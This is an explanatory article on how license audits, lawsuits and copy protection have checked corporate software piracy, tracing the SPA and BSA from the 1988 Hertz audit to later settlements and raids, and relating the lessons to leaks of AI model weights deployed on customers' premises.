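# License audits and lawsuits as the main check on corporate software piracy, and what they imply for leaks of AI model weights

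## What is corporate software piracy, and what do model weights have to do with it?

Corporate software piracy is the use of software by a company or other organization beyond what its license permits. A company that pays for a word processor or a database usually does not own the program. The vendor keeps the copyright and grants a license to install and use the software under certain conditions, such as a maximum number of computers, users or processors. A company with a license for ten computers commits piracy if it installs the software on an eleventh, even if it paid for the license in full and used a genuine disc.

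Most employees never read the license terms. *Beware of the Watchdog* (Sprague and Fish, 2005), a guide for Michigan lawyers, describes the usual license as a take-it-or-leave-it agreement that people click through while installing the program. In larger deals the two sides may negotiate and sign a written agreement, but the terms bind the company either way.

Three trade bodies did much of the early enforcement. The Software Publishers Association (SPA), an American group of software companies, lobbied and took action against piracy. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), funded by Microsoft, Adobe, Symantec and other vendors, pursued licensing violations on its members' behalf and by 2005 worked in more than 60 countries. In Britain, the Federation Against Software Theft (FAST) pressed Parliament for stronger copyright law and brought cases.

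### Four things called piracy

Software piracy is a broad term. *Computer Software Piracy*, an entry in the US Department of Energy's directives, applies it to any use or distribution that breaks copyright law or the terms of a license. According to London Business School's *hard facts about software piracy*, the BSA divided piracy into five types: copying by users, too many people on a network sharing one central copy, downloads from pirate sites, resellers loading unpaid software onto the machines they sell, and commercial counterfeiting. These types describe how the copying is done, but who does it and whether they know they are doing it are more useful for judging whom a lawsuit can deter. Sorting by those two questions gives four cases.

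The clearest case of corporate software piracy is a firm that copies software on purpose. For example, the manager of a design office buys one copy of a drafting program, tells the staff to install it on twenty machines, and saves nineteen license fees.

Accidental under-licensing can produce the same count, twenty installations against one license. A new hire gets a copy of a colleague's setup, or a merger brings in another firm's computers and bad records. Sometimes the company has paid, but for the wrong license. Vondran Legal's *types of software piracy*, a page by a law firm with an interest in such disputes, describes businesses that bought computers from a retail chain with the personal edition of Windows or Office preinstalled, and then found the BSA's lawyers treating them as pirates.

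Lost paperwork also made the category larger. In an audit, the BSA asked for proof of purchase for every installation. Most companies had not kept it, and Sprague and Fish write that the BSA therefore often required payment for software the business had legally bought. The BSA estimated at the time that ninety percent of companies had some exposure. It was an interested party, but the estimate is more plausible if missing receipts count as missing licenses.

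Counterfeiting differs from corporate piracy. Counterfeiters make copies to sell, often passing them off as genuine, and the buyer may not know they are fake. A counterfeiter has no license to exceed and no relationship with the vendor to protect.

Sometimes the user who doesn't pay for software is a state body, such as a ministry, an army or a state-owned company. The technique is ordinary end-user copying, which is presumably why neither the BSA's list nor the Department of Energy's has a separate heading for it. The difference is that sovereign immunity, the rule that bars most suits against a state in another state's courts, or in its own without its consent, can stop a claim before anyone counts the copies. A government that accepts copyright suits may still keep some privileges. Under the U.S. Code, the compiled federal statutes, a court in a copyright case can order one side to pay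 the other's costs, unless the side that would pay is the United States.

In America, the BSA mostly dealt with deliberate copying and accidental under-licensing. Sprague and Fish note that it rarely raided companies there because it saw most of its targets as its members' customers and unintentional infringers, not as dealers in counterfeits. This affected nearly every part of how the system worked, since the typical defendant had bought software from the plaintiff before and would probably need to buy more.

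### Copyright and contract

A vendor can rest a claim on either of two legal bases, and in a typical case it has both.

Copyright binds everyone, even people who never agreed to a license. To win an infringement suit, a vendor has to show that it owns the copyright in the program and that the defendant had unauthorized copies. It doesn't have to prove intent, so a firm can infringe through carelessness, but intent matters when the court sets damages.

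A contract binds only those who accepted the license, so it is useless against a thief or a counterfeiter. But it can give the vendor the right to inspect how a customer uses the software, which copyright alone does not. By 2005, according to Sprague and Fish, most software licenses had an audit clause, which requires the customer to allow these inspections. Some also made the customer pay for the inspection if it revealed a violation.

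Much of the fear comes from how much a vendor could collect. If the design office's drafting program costs $300 a copy, its nineteen unpaid copies come to $5,700. If that were the most the office could lose, it might as well wait for a complaint before paying, and few vendors would hire a lawyer to recover the money.

Under American law, a copyright owner can ask for statutory damages instead of proving its actual loss and the infringer's profits. The U.S. Code (2025) sets these damages at $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, as the court considers just, and allows up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was willful. According to the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, infringement is willful if the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the possibility. A court can reduce the award to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know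 it was infringing, but not if the work carried a proper copyright notice.

Until early 1989, statutory damages ordinarily ranged from $250 to $10,000, with a ceiling of $50,000 for willful infringement. Congress then doubled all three figures, and in 1999 it raised them by another 50 percent to their present level.

Statutory damages are counted per work infringed. Sprague and Fish make the common mistake of giving the range as "per infringement". According to the congressional notes printed with the U.S. Code, someone who infringes a single work owes a single award, "no matter how many acts of infringement are involved". So the design office with nineteen extra copies of one drafting program faces one award of at most $150,000, and so does a firm with two hundred extra copies. A firm with one unlicensed copy each of ten different programs faces ten awards, which total between $7,500 and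 $300,000 in the ordinary case and up to $1.5 million if it acted willfully. All the parts of a compilation count as one work, so a vendor that sells several programs as a single suite may be able to claim only one award.

Few other countries do this. The legal scholars Samuelson and Wheatland call the United States an outlier for letting copyright plaintiffs choose such an award at any time before final judgment, and they complain that the law gives little guidance on where in the range it should fall. The top of the range is two hundred times the bottom. A company that received a demand letter could know exactly how many infringing copies it had and still have very little idea what a judge would make it pay.

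### Prevention and deterrence

According to the same congressional notes, the minimum award is meant to preserve the law's "intended deterrent effect". Deterrence works through fear of later punishment, so it leaves the act possible. A vendor can also try to make copying impossible, or at least tiresome, through copy protection. Examples include a disc that ordinary drives cannot duplicate, a plug that the program needs in order to start, and activation of the kind Microsoft uses, where a new installation stops working unless it is registered with the company.

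A technical lock, such as product activation, puts the same obstacle in front of an honest accountant and a criminal gang, and it works whether or not they fear the consequences of copying. Its weakness is that one skilled person may be enough to defeat it, after which the unlocked copy can spread to people with no skill. Locks also tend to prevent less than their makers suggest. Cherry (2010), writing for a firm of independent analysts who follow Microsoft, pointed out in *Types of Software Piracy* that the company promoted activation as a defense against counterfeiters and malicious software, when it dealt with only one form of piracy, copying in breach of the license.

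Deterrence depends much more on the target's legal exposure, meaning everything it stands to lose through claims, settlements, judgments or prosecution, weighted by how likely each is. An engineering firm with two hundred employees has a lot of exposure because it has a fixed address, a bank account and a reputation, and any employee might report it. A street seller of copied discs may be judgment-proof, meaning he has too few reachable assets to pay what a court could award. If so, raising the penalty from $30,000 to $150,000 would not deter him any more. A foreign ministry may have plenty of money but be outside the reach of any court.

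A vendor may also never find out that a lock has failed, whereas if the threat of a lawsuit doesn't stop an office from installing too many copies, the vendor can still discover the extra copies, collect payment for them, and have the office delete or license them. This almost completely remedies under-licensing, because the copies were on the firm's own computers all along.

### Model weights on a customer's machines

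An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with the files and suitable computers can run the model. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a security guide from the American research organization RAND, treats weights as the core intellectual property of an AI system and warns that a thief could use them to replicate the model or prepare attacks on it. It recommends technical protections: encrypting the weights, restricting access to them, and keeping them on secure servers and off local devices.

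Developers of closed models, who do not publish their models' weights, long protected those weights by not giving them to customers. Customers sent questions over the network to a model running on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controlled, and received answers. They could break the terms of service, but they had no weight file to copy.

Some customers cannot work like that because they have to keep their data on their own sites, as banks, ministries and armed forces often do. Shirodkar (2025), writing for Google in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, said such organizations had been left with open-source models and tools. Vendors can serve them through on-premises deployment, which means running the vendor's software or model on the customer's own machines or, more loosely, on machines inside the customer's building. Google announced in April 2025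 that it would offer its Gemini models this way. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model available on-premises, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI did not support on-premises deployment of their latest models. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Gemini became generally available that August on air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks.

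Anthropic and OpenAI have now followed Google. On December 2, 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced that customers could run Anthropic's Claude models inside their own data centers for the first time. It listed the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras among the interested customers. The available models include Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, as well as Claude Fable in a limited number of regions (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*). A day later, Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models were becoming available through the same service.

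These arrangements differ in how much the customer controls. Under Amazon's, the customer provides space and power, while AWS, Amazon's cloud division, installs and operates the machines. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions of Google's. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies, while in the connected version Google manages the software on the customer's own hardware. The connected version most resembles the position of a software maker in 1990, whose program ran on a computer that somebody else owned. In the air-gapped version, the vendor has no network connection to the site and so cannot monitor it remotely, a problem the software maker also had.

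Once a model's weights are in another organization's building, the developer can try to lock them, make the customer afraid to misuse them, or both. So far the companies talk mostly about locks. Google's announcement mentions Nvidia's confidential computing, hardware that protects data even while a chip is working on it. According to a Ukrainian-language report, *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026), Amazon named its own isolation hardware, Nitro v7, as one reason Anthropic allowed on-premises use at all. But Amazon describes that isolation as keeping AWS and Anthropic away from the customer's prompts, which protects the customer. The security requirements that Anthropic set, and that Amazon says it meets, are presumably what keep the customer away from the weights.

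A customer that runs a licensed model for more users than it has paid for is under-licensed, just as it would be with office software, and the developer can send a bill. Leaks are harder to remedy. An extra copy of a spreadsheet program costs its maker one fee and usually stays in the department that installed it, but weights that reach the open internet can be copied without limit, and no settlement can recover them. Statutory damages are also poorly suited to leaked weights. Whether copyright protects weights at all is unsettled, and if it does, a whole model might well count as one work, which would cap the statutory award for the leak at $150,000.

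## Why did business software makers drop copy protection and turn to the law?

In the mid-1980s, business software commonly came with copy protection. Often a program would not run unless its original floppy disk was in the drive. By the end of 1988, Ashton-Tate, Autodesk and Lotus, three leading makers of software for personal computers, had removed copy protection from their main products in the United States, mostly because it annoyed paying customers and led to few extra sales. At the time, no one had a working system of audits to replace it.

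### Locks and paying customers

Copy protection on the early spreadsheet VisiCalc ruined some genuine disks, its co-creator Dan Bricklin recalled at the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004), a recorded discussion among people who had worked in the industry. His company assumed that pirates would test a copied disk by running it, so the program overwrote its own disk when it ran. Genuine disks had a tab that was supposed to stop the drive from writing to them. But Apple had not checked the switches that detected the tab, and some drives ignored it, so the program overwrote genuine disks too.

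Copy protection inconvenienced legitimate customers even when it worked as designed. Ashton-Tate, which made the database program dBASE, announced on August 19, 1986 that it would remove copy protection from all its products. An executive quoted by Ashton-Tate (1986) said the reason was customers' trouble installing and backing up programs on hard disks. Hard disks let people keep their programs inside the computer, which was much less useful if they still needed the original floppy. The price stayed the same, and people who had bought a protected copy before July 5 could pay $45 to exchange it for an unprotected one. In the same statement, the company said illegal copying was increasing and that it would "vigorously enforce our copyrights". The following spring, Ashton-Tate (1987) removed copy protection from its business graphics programs too.

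Autodesk's experience is the closest thing to an experiment on copy protection. Its drafting program AutoCAD used a hardware lock, a small device on the computer's serial port that had to answer a challenge from the program. Autodesk added the lock to foreign versions in May 1985 and to the American version in June 1986, according to the release history on Fourmilab, the website of John Walker, Autodesk's president at the time. American customers were furious, and competitors advertised that their own products had no lock. Autodesk dropped the lock within six months. In *Removing the Hardware Lock*, the memo announcing the decision, Walker (1986) told employees that the lock had used up customers' good will without greatly increasing sales.

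Accounts differ on how removing copy protection affected sales. Bricklin said that sales of all products rose once the locks came off. Walker wrote in Fourmilab's *The Hardware Lock Strikes Back* (1990) that AutoCAD's sales didn't change when the lock was added or when it was removed. Neither man had a controlled comparison, and Walker was by then arguing against a new lock. He had also admitted in 1986 that some owners of bootleg copies might be waiting to see whether Autodesk would give in before they bought, so five months may have been too short a test. Still, neither company found that copy protection turned many pirates into buyers. One reason is that it didn't make copying much harder. *Microcomputer Security* (1986), an American government article, noted that some vendors already sold packages reputed to bypass copy protection.

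Competition made it hard for any one company to keep copy protection. In September 1987, Lotus announced that the next versions of its spreadsheet 1-2-3 would be unprotected. An analyst told InfoWorld (1987) that Lotus had to respond to new spreadsheets from Microsoft and Borland, neither of which would be copy-protected. Lotus did not promise to remove the protection from the version people already owned, but according to DOS Days' *Lotus 123*, a hobbyist's history, a pack of utilities released in late 1988 did so.

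Some of Lotus's corporate customers were sorry to lose copy protection. A vice president at the Bank of New England told InfoWorld that it helped her control staff who might duplicate a copy of 1-2-3 instead of buying one. A manager at the manufacturer Eaton, who had several thousand copies of Lotus programs to track, said tracking them was harder when people could copy the disks freely. Copy protection had prevented these companies from accidentally using more copies than they had licensed, and now their managers would have to prevent that themselves.

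At the Computer History Museum workshop, an unnamed speaker said that the Defense Department had ended copy protection by refusing to buy locked software for a large contract Lotus was bidding on. The speaker had only heard this and asked for a historian to check it. InfoWorld's report at the time attributed the change to rivals' unlocked products and user complaints, and did not mention the Defense Department. Even if the story is true, it can't be the whole explanation, because Ashton-Tate and Autodesk had unlocked their American products the year before Lotus's announcement.

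A lock on every product would have removed the competitive problem. The Association of Data Processing Service Organizations (ADAPSO), an older trade group for software and computer services, had proposed a voluntary standard under which each program disk would come with a memory chip. Two weeks before Ashton-Tate's announcement, BusinessWeek's *A Software Anti-Piracy Plan Gets the Heave-Ho* (1986) reported that ADAPSO was abandoning the idea because it ran against industry trends.

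### The first corporate audit

ADAPSO was also badly placed to sue. Luanne Johnson, a historian of the industry, told the Computer History Museum workshop that ADAPSO's software section once found a definite violation at a big company and wanted to sue. But the company was a major customer of another section's members, systems integrators who assembled computer systems for large companies, so ADAPSO decided not to. It kept to persuasion, with brochures like *Thou Shalt Not Dupe*, which asked readers to think twice before requesting an illegal copy and three times before offering to make one.

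The SPA was more willing to sue, though it did little about piracy in its first four years. Ken Wasch, a government lawyer, formed it in 1984, and its first members mostly made games and educational software. Microsoft, Lotus and Ashton-Tate joined in 1987. Wasch called the early SPA a "paper tiger" on piracy. It gave interviews, ran a few advertisements and set up a hotline that hardly anyone called.

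Individual vendors did sue in those years, but their targets were people who copied software as a business. Ashton-Tate (1986) announced that December that it had sued Softsave, a Vancouver firm it accused of copying its programs and renting them out for $15. Lotus, Microsoft and several others joined as plaintiffs. Suing a rental shop was a much easier decision than suing a large corporation that bought hundreds of copies.

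In 1988 the SPA received a report about the car rental company Hertz, which was buying a lot of software for its offices in Oklahoma City. Wasch wrote to Hertz's general counsel asking for an immediate audit, and the two men went to the offices together. Hertz sent 40 to 50 people to check what was on the roughly 500 computers there, while Wasch used its purchase records to see how many licenses it had for each program. He planned to charge a penalty equal to the list price of every copy beyond that number.

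Around two in the morning, with the count still rising, Hertz's general counsel offered $70,000 to stop the count. Wasch, who had no experience to go on, refused. When the teams finished, they found that Hertz had licenses for 96 percent of its software, and the SPA settled for about $30,000.

Wasch was recalling this sixteen years later, but his figures are consistent with each other. Another participant at the workshop gave the price of Lotus 1-2-3 as $495, so a $30,000 penalty would equal the price of about sixty copies. If each of the 500 computers had three programs, that would be 4 percent of the 1,500 copies.

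Hertz could have turned Wasch away, since the SPA had no power to search its offices. Asked why it didn't, Wasch said Hertz knew the SPA was acting for Microsoft, WordPerfect, Ashton-Tate and Lotus, and believed those companies would sue. Accused companies, then and later, usually responded, "Don't sue us. We'll pay for the licenses and pay you the penalty." The $70,000 offer is also easier to understand given the statutory damages of the time, which could have reached $100,000 for willful copying of just two programs.

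Hertz had paid for 96 percent of its software before the SPA had audited anyone, which is evidence against the idea that audits made companies honest. But Hertz was hardly typical. Wasch thought it one of the best organized companies in the world, and he recalled much lower levels of licensing at other firms in those years. Burton Grad, who had worked in the mainframe business, gave a different reason for companies to pay. In his experience, under-licensing usually began with a junior employee trying to protect a budget, and senior managers almost always fixed it once they heard. Among small firms, though, Oscar Schachter, a lawyer, found several in 1992 and 1993 where the whole office, often seven to twelve people, used one copy of a word processor and one copy of a spreadsheet.

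The SPA turned the Hertz method into a program that made money, with settlements peaking at around $3.5 million a year. It filed only one or two lawsuits a year, and in fifteen years it took one case to trial, against a software rental business on Long Island. The SPA won, but the defendant went bankrupt and the SPA collected nothing. One participant recalled suing a 15-year-old boy in San Francisco, a case that ended with his mother making him write a note. Companies were better targets than the rental business, and much better than people copying games at home.

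In 1988 Microsoft, Aldus, Lotus, WordPerfect and Ashton-Tate founded the BSA to fight piracy abroad, while the SPA kept the United States, though this division of territory did not last. Foreign cases needed a great deal of cash, and the SPA's American audits were producing it, so companies that supported both groups told Wasch to give the BSA some. They argued that the SPA was earning the money from piracy of their products, so they should decide where it went. Wasch reluctantly gave the BSA more than $1 million over several years. In 1990 the companies pushed the two groups into what they called a merger, but the groups shared no staff or assets.

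### Why a lock might lose money and a threat might make it

Gopal and Sanders (1992), in *The Effect of Preventive and Deterrent Software Piracy Strategies on Producer Profits*, offered an economic explanation for the change. They treated pirates as members of a club who buy one copy and share it. If the price is P and the club has n members, each member's cost is

P/n + cn

The first term is each member's share of the price. The second is the trouble of sharing, which includes defeating the copy protection and going through the one registered owner for help. Stronger copy protection raises c. A larger club reduces each member's share of the price but increases the trouble, and the sum of the two terms is smallest when the club has √(P/c) members.

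Suppose that c is $4 and that the publisher's most profitable price is $400. Clubs will then have ten members, and each member bears $80, made up of $40 toward the price and $40 of trouble. If the publisher builds a lock that is twice as troublesome, c rises to $8. Smaller clubs mean more sales, but the extra trouble also drives users away unless the publisher cuts its price. Gopal and Sanders assume that demand falls in a straight line as the total each user bears rises. On that assumption, the best price drops to $200 and the club to five members. The publisher sells twice as many copies at half the price, so its revenue is unchanged even though it has paid for a better lock.

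Deterrence instead works in the model through fear of being caught, which divides the size of the club that people would otherwise form by some factor. If that factor is two, and c is still $4, the publisher's best price becomes $256 and the club has four members. Each user still bears $80 in all, but $64 of it now goes to the publisher and only $16 is trouble. Revenue rises by 60 percent, and profit rises too if the deterrence campaign costs less than the extra revenue.

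The two results differ because the model treats the inconvenience of a lock as a loss to the user, but assumes that the risk of a fine only makes sharing clubs smaller. If users counted the expected fine as part of the cost of sharing, a stronger threat would make some of them give up the software altogether, as a stronger lock does.

The result about locks also covers only locks weak enough for clubs to survive. A mediocre lock wastes money in this model, but a very good one could be worth a lot. Gopal and Sanders show that sharing stops once c exceeds a quarter of the price. In the example, a publisher that could push c just above $20 could charge $80 and sell everyone their own copy. The same number of users would each pay $80 instead of $40, doubling its revenue.

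The model also leaves out what happened to Ashton-Tate and Autodesk, because in it copy protection never inconveniences anyone who buys their own copy. Borland's prices suggest that the inconvenience to honest buyers mattered. In early 1985 the company sold its desktop organizer Sidekick for $55 with copy protection and $85 without, according to smoliva's *Computer Chronicles Revisited 29*. The protected version wouldn't run on IBM's PCjr. Some people who paid the extra $30 presumably meant to share the program, but others just wanted it to work.

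To test whether threats shrink clubs, Gopal and Sanders surveyed MBA students and got 123 usable responses. About half the students received a page on copyright law, its penalties and the SPA's audits. All of them rated how acceptable it was for an architect to copy an expensive program for his home, a relative, a colleague and the whole office. On a combined scale from 4 to 20, the students who got the page showed about 1.3 points more disapproval, after adjusting for their answers to separate questions on business ethics. The effect is statistically significant, but the survey measured what students said just after reading a warning, not how much they copied, and no company took part. The journal version, *Preventive and Deterrent Controls for Software Piracy* (Gopal and Sanders, 1997), reached the same conclusion, apparently with the same sample.

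Gopal and Sanders also noted that publishers began active educational and legislative campaigns at about the time they removed their locks. But the SPA didn't audit a company until two years after Ashton-Tate unlocked dBASE, so for a time vendors had neither good locks nor a credible legal threat. Apparently they could manage without either. Bricklin said that vendors came to see some illegal copies as useful, because people who learned a program for free might later buy it. Walker was "absolutely convinced" that piracy had helped AutoCAD dominate the American market.

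### The locks that stayed

Autodesk kept the lock on AutoCAD outside the United States and Canada, and Walker reported none of the trouble there that the company had faced at home. The lock was weak by Gopal and Sanders's standard. Two American offices sharing a $2,850 copy would each save $1,425, so a lock would have to cause each office at least $1,425 worth of trouble to make sharing pointless. But in 1990 Walker expected programs that defeated a new American lock to sell for under $100.

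*Incentives, Deterrence, and Defence* (Walker, 1991) reports that the lock nearly doubled the cost of producing each locked copy of AutoCAD, and that development and support added millions of dollars a year. Users could get around it in Release 11 by changing a single bit of the program. Autodesk kept the lock because it believed it would lose even more in sales without it. One plausible reason it used the lock only in some countries is that a threat to sue was worth less in many of them, which left Autodesk with little else to rely on.

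Some of Autodesk's managers wanted the American lock back too, largely because dealers were struggling to make money. The rival drafting program MicroStation already used the same kind of device. On January 29, 1990, developers learned that the next American release would have a lock. Walker, who no longer ran the company, wrote a long protest and prepared a full-page advertisement to shareholders for *The Wall Street Journal*. Autodesk dropped the plan the next day. MicroStation's buyers evidently put up with a lock, so the anger in 1986 may have been as much about AutoCAD's customers losing a freedom they already had as about the device itself.

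Walker also doubted that lawsuits worked. In 1991 he wrote that no vendor or group of vendors had deterred piracy by legal threats "except at the margin", and he wanted Autodesk to offer paying customers things that pirates could not have, such as a worldwide network for AutoCAD users. Ashton-Tate had done something similar on the day it dropped copy protection, announcing telephone support plans for individuals and a $4,000-a-year program for corporations. Online subscriptions later took this idea much further, and they could instead explain any fall in piracy that vendors credit to enforcement.

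Copy protection eventually returned to ordinary business software as product activation. Honest customers don't need the key disk or the plug, which removes much of what people hated in 1986, and a vendor that can check copies over the internet can also find out who is using an unpaid one. Autodesk now uses both technical checks and license reviews. It periodically tests its software for signs that a copy is not genuine, and its *Work Safer with Genuine AutoCAD* warns that the company may notify the user of an invalid copy and may also review a customer's licenses.

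## How did a Business Software Alliance case run, from tip to settlement?

The SPA's founder had gone to Hertz's offices in person for the 1988 audit. By the 2000s the BSA was also working in the United States, and it seldom had to visit the companies it accused. It sent a letter, and the company counted its own software and reported the result. Redmond Channel Partner's *How the BSA Nets Piracy Suspects*, part of an Associated Press (AP) investigation from November 2007, described this as getting companies to convict themselves.

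### The tip

Most cases began with a tip from a current or former employee. Bob Kruger, who ran the BSA's enforcement from 1993 to 2005, said in ABA Journal's *Computer Cops on the Case* that "all it takes is one unhappy employee". In Britain, where the BSA offered up to £10,000 for information, most callers to its hotline were former IT employees, according to Out-Law's *£10,000 reward for information on use of pirate software*. The BSA thought they called mainly out of personal grudges or a sense of responsibility.

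For years the BSA paid American informants nothing and relied on advertisements with the slogan "Nail Your Boss!". Redmond Channel Partner's *Software Piracy Fight Makes Enemies*, the main article in the AP investigation, reports that the BSA began offering rewards of up to $50,000 in 2005 and raised the limit to $200,000 in 2006 and $1 million in 2007. Qualters (2007), in *Anti-Piracy Program Offers $1M Bounty To Whistleblowers*, described the million-dollar offer as lasting only from July to October, but the BSA's current terms still include it.

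No informant was likely to collect the $1 million reward. It required a settlement of more than $15 million, and the BSA's largest by 2007, with an unnamed international media company, was $3.5 million. A settlement of that size would earn the informant at most $250,000 on the current scale. Most settlements were far smaller, and one between $15,000 and $100,000 now earns no more than $5,000. Insurance Journal (2009) reported that the BSA had paid 42 people a total of $136,100 the year before, or about $3,240 each on average. Even so, Jenny Blank, the BSA's enforcement director in 2007, said the bigger advertised reward was bringing in more leads, although about half of all informants didn't want any money.

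The rewards gave an employee who found unlicensed software a reason not to tell the boss. The BSA refuses to pay anyone who installed the software, unless a supervisor ordered it, but the AP pointed out that the BSA could still bring a case on a tip from someone who had let the problem grow. The current terms also rule out a reward if either side files a lawsuit, so an informant can be paid only if the case settles without one.

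Before writing to the company, the BSA took a detailed statement from the informant and checked whether the company had bought and registered licenses for the software, according to Sprague and Fish. They add that the BSA did not discount a tip because the informant was disgruntled. Sometimes a vendor started the case after noticing that a company had bought far fewer licenses than it had employees. Sales records alone could not prove infringement, because some employees might never use the program and the company might have bought copies that it never registered. The BSA needed to know what was on the company's computers, and asking the company was the easiest way to find out.

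### The letter and the self-audit

A law firm acting for the BSA then wrote to the company's management. The lawyers usually listed the programs in question, warned of penalties of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, and offered to stay out of court if the company audited its own computers. They also told the company to preserve the installed software as evidence.

The BSA's lawyers told companies not to buy the missing licenses, or any other software from the vendors involved, while a case was open. The BSA's claim depended on the difference between what a company had installed and what it had bought, and new purchases would have obscured that difference. Tom Adolph, a lawyer who defended companies against the BSA, called the instruction improper. Some cases lasted a year or two, during which a company that obeyed couldn't buy software it needed from those vendors.

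The company then searched its computers for programs made by the BSA's members, checked them against its purchase records, and sent the results to the BSA's lawyers, who used them to calculate how much money to demand.

Rob Scott, another defense lawyer, told the AP that "No target of the BSA is legally obligated to cooperate", and defense lawyers considered the request for a self-audit misleading. The letter itself did not oblige a company to cooperate, but Sprague and Fish note that an audit clause in the software license could give further authority for an audit. They also warn that the BSA might already have enough information from its informant to get a court order.

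Lawyers disagreed about how a company should respond. Scott and Adolph wanted the company's own lawyers to run the audit and decide which licenses it needed, since attorney-client privilege might then keep the findings from the BSA. The BSA could still sue over past infringement, but Adolph thought the BSA was unlikely to spend the money. Sprague and Fish recommended hiring a lawyer and preparing to cooperate. They expected courts to make a company disclose the underlying facts, such as what software it had installed, even in states that protected its confidential assessment of its own conduct.

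Companies often found it harder to prove they had paid for software than to count their copies. By the AP's account, the BSA treated software as pirated if the company couldn't produce a receipt, no matter how long ago it had bought the program. The BSA didn't accept a box or a certificate of authenticity as proof, arguing that the software could still have come from an illegitimate source. In 2005, Sprague and Fish had listed packaging and certificates among the documents that could end an investigation, so the BSA may have become stricter or varied its practice. Requiring receipts made sense against counterfeits, but it also caught businesses that had bought used computers with software already on them.

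### The demand

The BSA generally demanded at least twice the retail price of the software it considered unlicensed, plus legal fees. For programs sold as a suite, it also sought the price of each program separately, which came to much more than the price of the suite.

Suppose that an office has 20 extra copies of a $300 office suite. It would have paid $6,000 for the licenses. But the word processor, the spreadsheet and the other programs in the suite cost more than $1,000 when bought one by one, so the BSA could start from $20,000 and double it:

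20 × $1,000 × 2 = $40,000

The office also has to pay legal fees. If it wants to keep using the suite, it has to buy the 20 licenses too, which brings the total to at least $46,000, more than seven times what it would have paid to license the software from the start.

Scott argued that pricing a suite by its parts misrepresented copyright law, which counts a compilation as one work when a court sets statutory damages. The BSA replied that he was misdefining "compilation". If the suite is one work and the office did not infringe willfully, a court could award at most $30,000 in statutory damages for all 20 copies, less than the BSA demanded. If the suite is four works, the limit is $120,000.

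Neil MacBride, the BSA's head of legal affairs, called the figures in the law "draconian" and said the BSA gave violators a break by seeking less. That is true compared with the maximum award, but a court could also award far less.

The BSA demanded $67,000 from Michael Gaertner, an architect who ran a ten-person firm in Galveston, Texas. That was most of a year's profit, and the BSA threatened to seek more in court. "It just scared the hell out of me," he told the AP. Some of his employees had been unable to open files with the firm's drafting software, so they had broken company rules and installed unlicensed programs they found on their own. Gaertner had also lost the receipts for legitimate purchases, so the demand may have included software the firm had already paid for. He blamed his own lack of knowledge and sloppy record-keeping, and settled at a cost of $40,000.

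The BSA also pursued companies with very few unlicensed copies. In 2005 an audit of Mediaport Entertainment, in Salt Lake City, found two unlicensed copies of Microsoft software with a retail value of $6,500. The BSA pressed for $16,500, about two and a half times that value, and they settled for an undisclosed amount. Blank told the AP that it wasn't worth the BSA's time to chase "onesy, twosy random noncompliance". She said she didn't recall the Mediaport case.

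### The settlement and the press release

A settlement usually required more than a payment. In March 2010, BSA's *Systems Technologies Provider Pays $156,000 in Damages to Settle Claims* announced a settlement with Scheidt & Bachmann USA, a Massachusetts company that makes payment systems for car parks and public transport. The company paid $156,002 and agreed to delete its unlicensed copies, buy any licenses it still needed and manage its software better. In return for such terms, a company got a release from liability. Johnson warns in *Key Provisions in Software Settlement Agreements* that the release often depended on the accuracy of the self-audit, so a company that left out some copies could pay and still face a claim.

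The BSA kept the settlement money to fund its own operations and did not share it with the vendors whose copyrights the company had infringed. The vendors benefited when the company bought the missing licenses.

The two sides also negotiated over publicity. The BSA's announcements typically named the company and the amount, and sometimes included a grateful statement from one of the company's managers. Scheidt & Bachmann's vice president of administration said that working with the BSA had given the company an opportunity to correct any unlicensed use. Some companies apparently negotiated to stay anonymous. BSA's *Record Period of Settlements Underscores Persistent Software Piracy Problem in the U.S* (2012) announced eight settlements of between $120,000 and $625,000. It named six of the companies but described the other two only as a major defense contractor and a network of car dealerships.

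Companies that settled benefited from having any promise of confidentiality in writing. After Microsoft settled with the Taiwan Trade Center in Puerto Rico, the BSA immediately published a press release, even though the settlement was confidential. Sprague and Fish report that a federal court ordered the BSA to comply with the agreement and pay the legal fees from the dispute.

If a company wouldn't settle, the BSA could arrange for a member to sue. Autodesk, for example, sued a Nevada engineering business in June 2008 after the out-of-court audit failed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *BSA Settles Lawsuit Against Nevada-Based Engineering Company for $205,000*. The case settled by December without a trial.

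### Raids

The BSA could also ask a court to authorize a surprise raid to search a company's computers for evidence. It filed its complaint under seal so that the company would not hear of it. Blank said the BSA did this only when it suspected that a company might destroy the evidence. Kruger listed ten states, including California, Texas and New York, where courts had ordered raids based on informants' reports, and said there were others. Even after a raid, the case rarely went further in court; Blank told the AP that companies "settle on dollar amounts."

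The best-known American raid was on Ernie Ball, a maker of guitar strings, around 2000. The AP put the settlement at $90,000. Jaquith (2003), in *Sterling Ball Unlikely Linux Guru*, a blog post about an interview with chief executive Sterling Ball, gave it as $100,000 for a few dozen unlicensed copies, about 8 percent of the company's software. Microsoft then sent other businesses in the region a flyer that offered discounts on licenses and reminded them not to end up like Ernie Ball. Ball was so angry that he swore off Microsoft's products and moved the company to open-source software, which anyone may copy.

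Raids were much more common abroad. In one year, courts in Europe, the Middle East and Africa authorized 1,372 raids on companies, and the BSA began 1,203 legal actions there, according to Out-Law's *BSA wins €4 million in unlicensed software fines*. Companies in the region paid the BSA almost €4 million that year, in amounts from €10,000 to almost €300,000. Since each payment was at least €10,000, there were fewer than 400 of them, so most of the raids and legal actions brought in no money that year.

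### Small businesses and the case against the BSA

In 2006 the BSA collected $13 million from companies in North America, and the AP calculated that almost 90 percent of it came from small businesses. Settlements worldwide rose 53 percent that year to $56 million.

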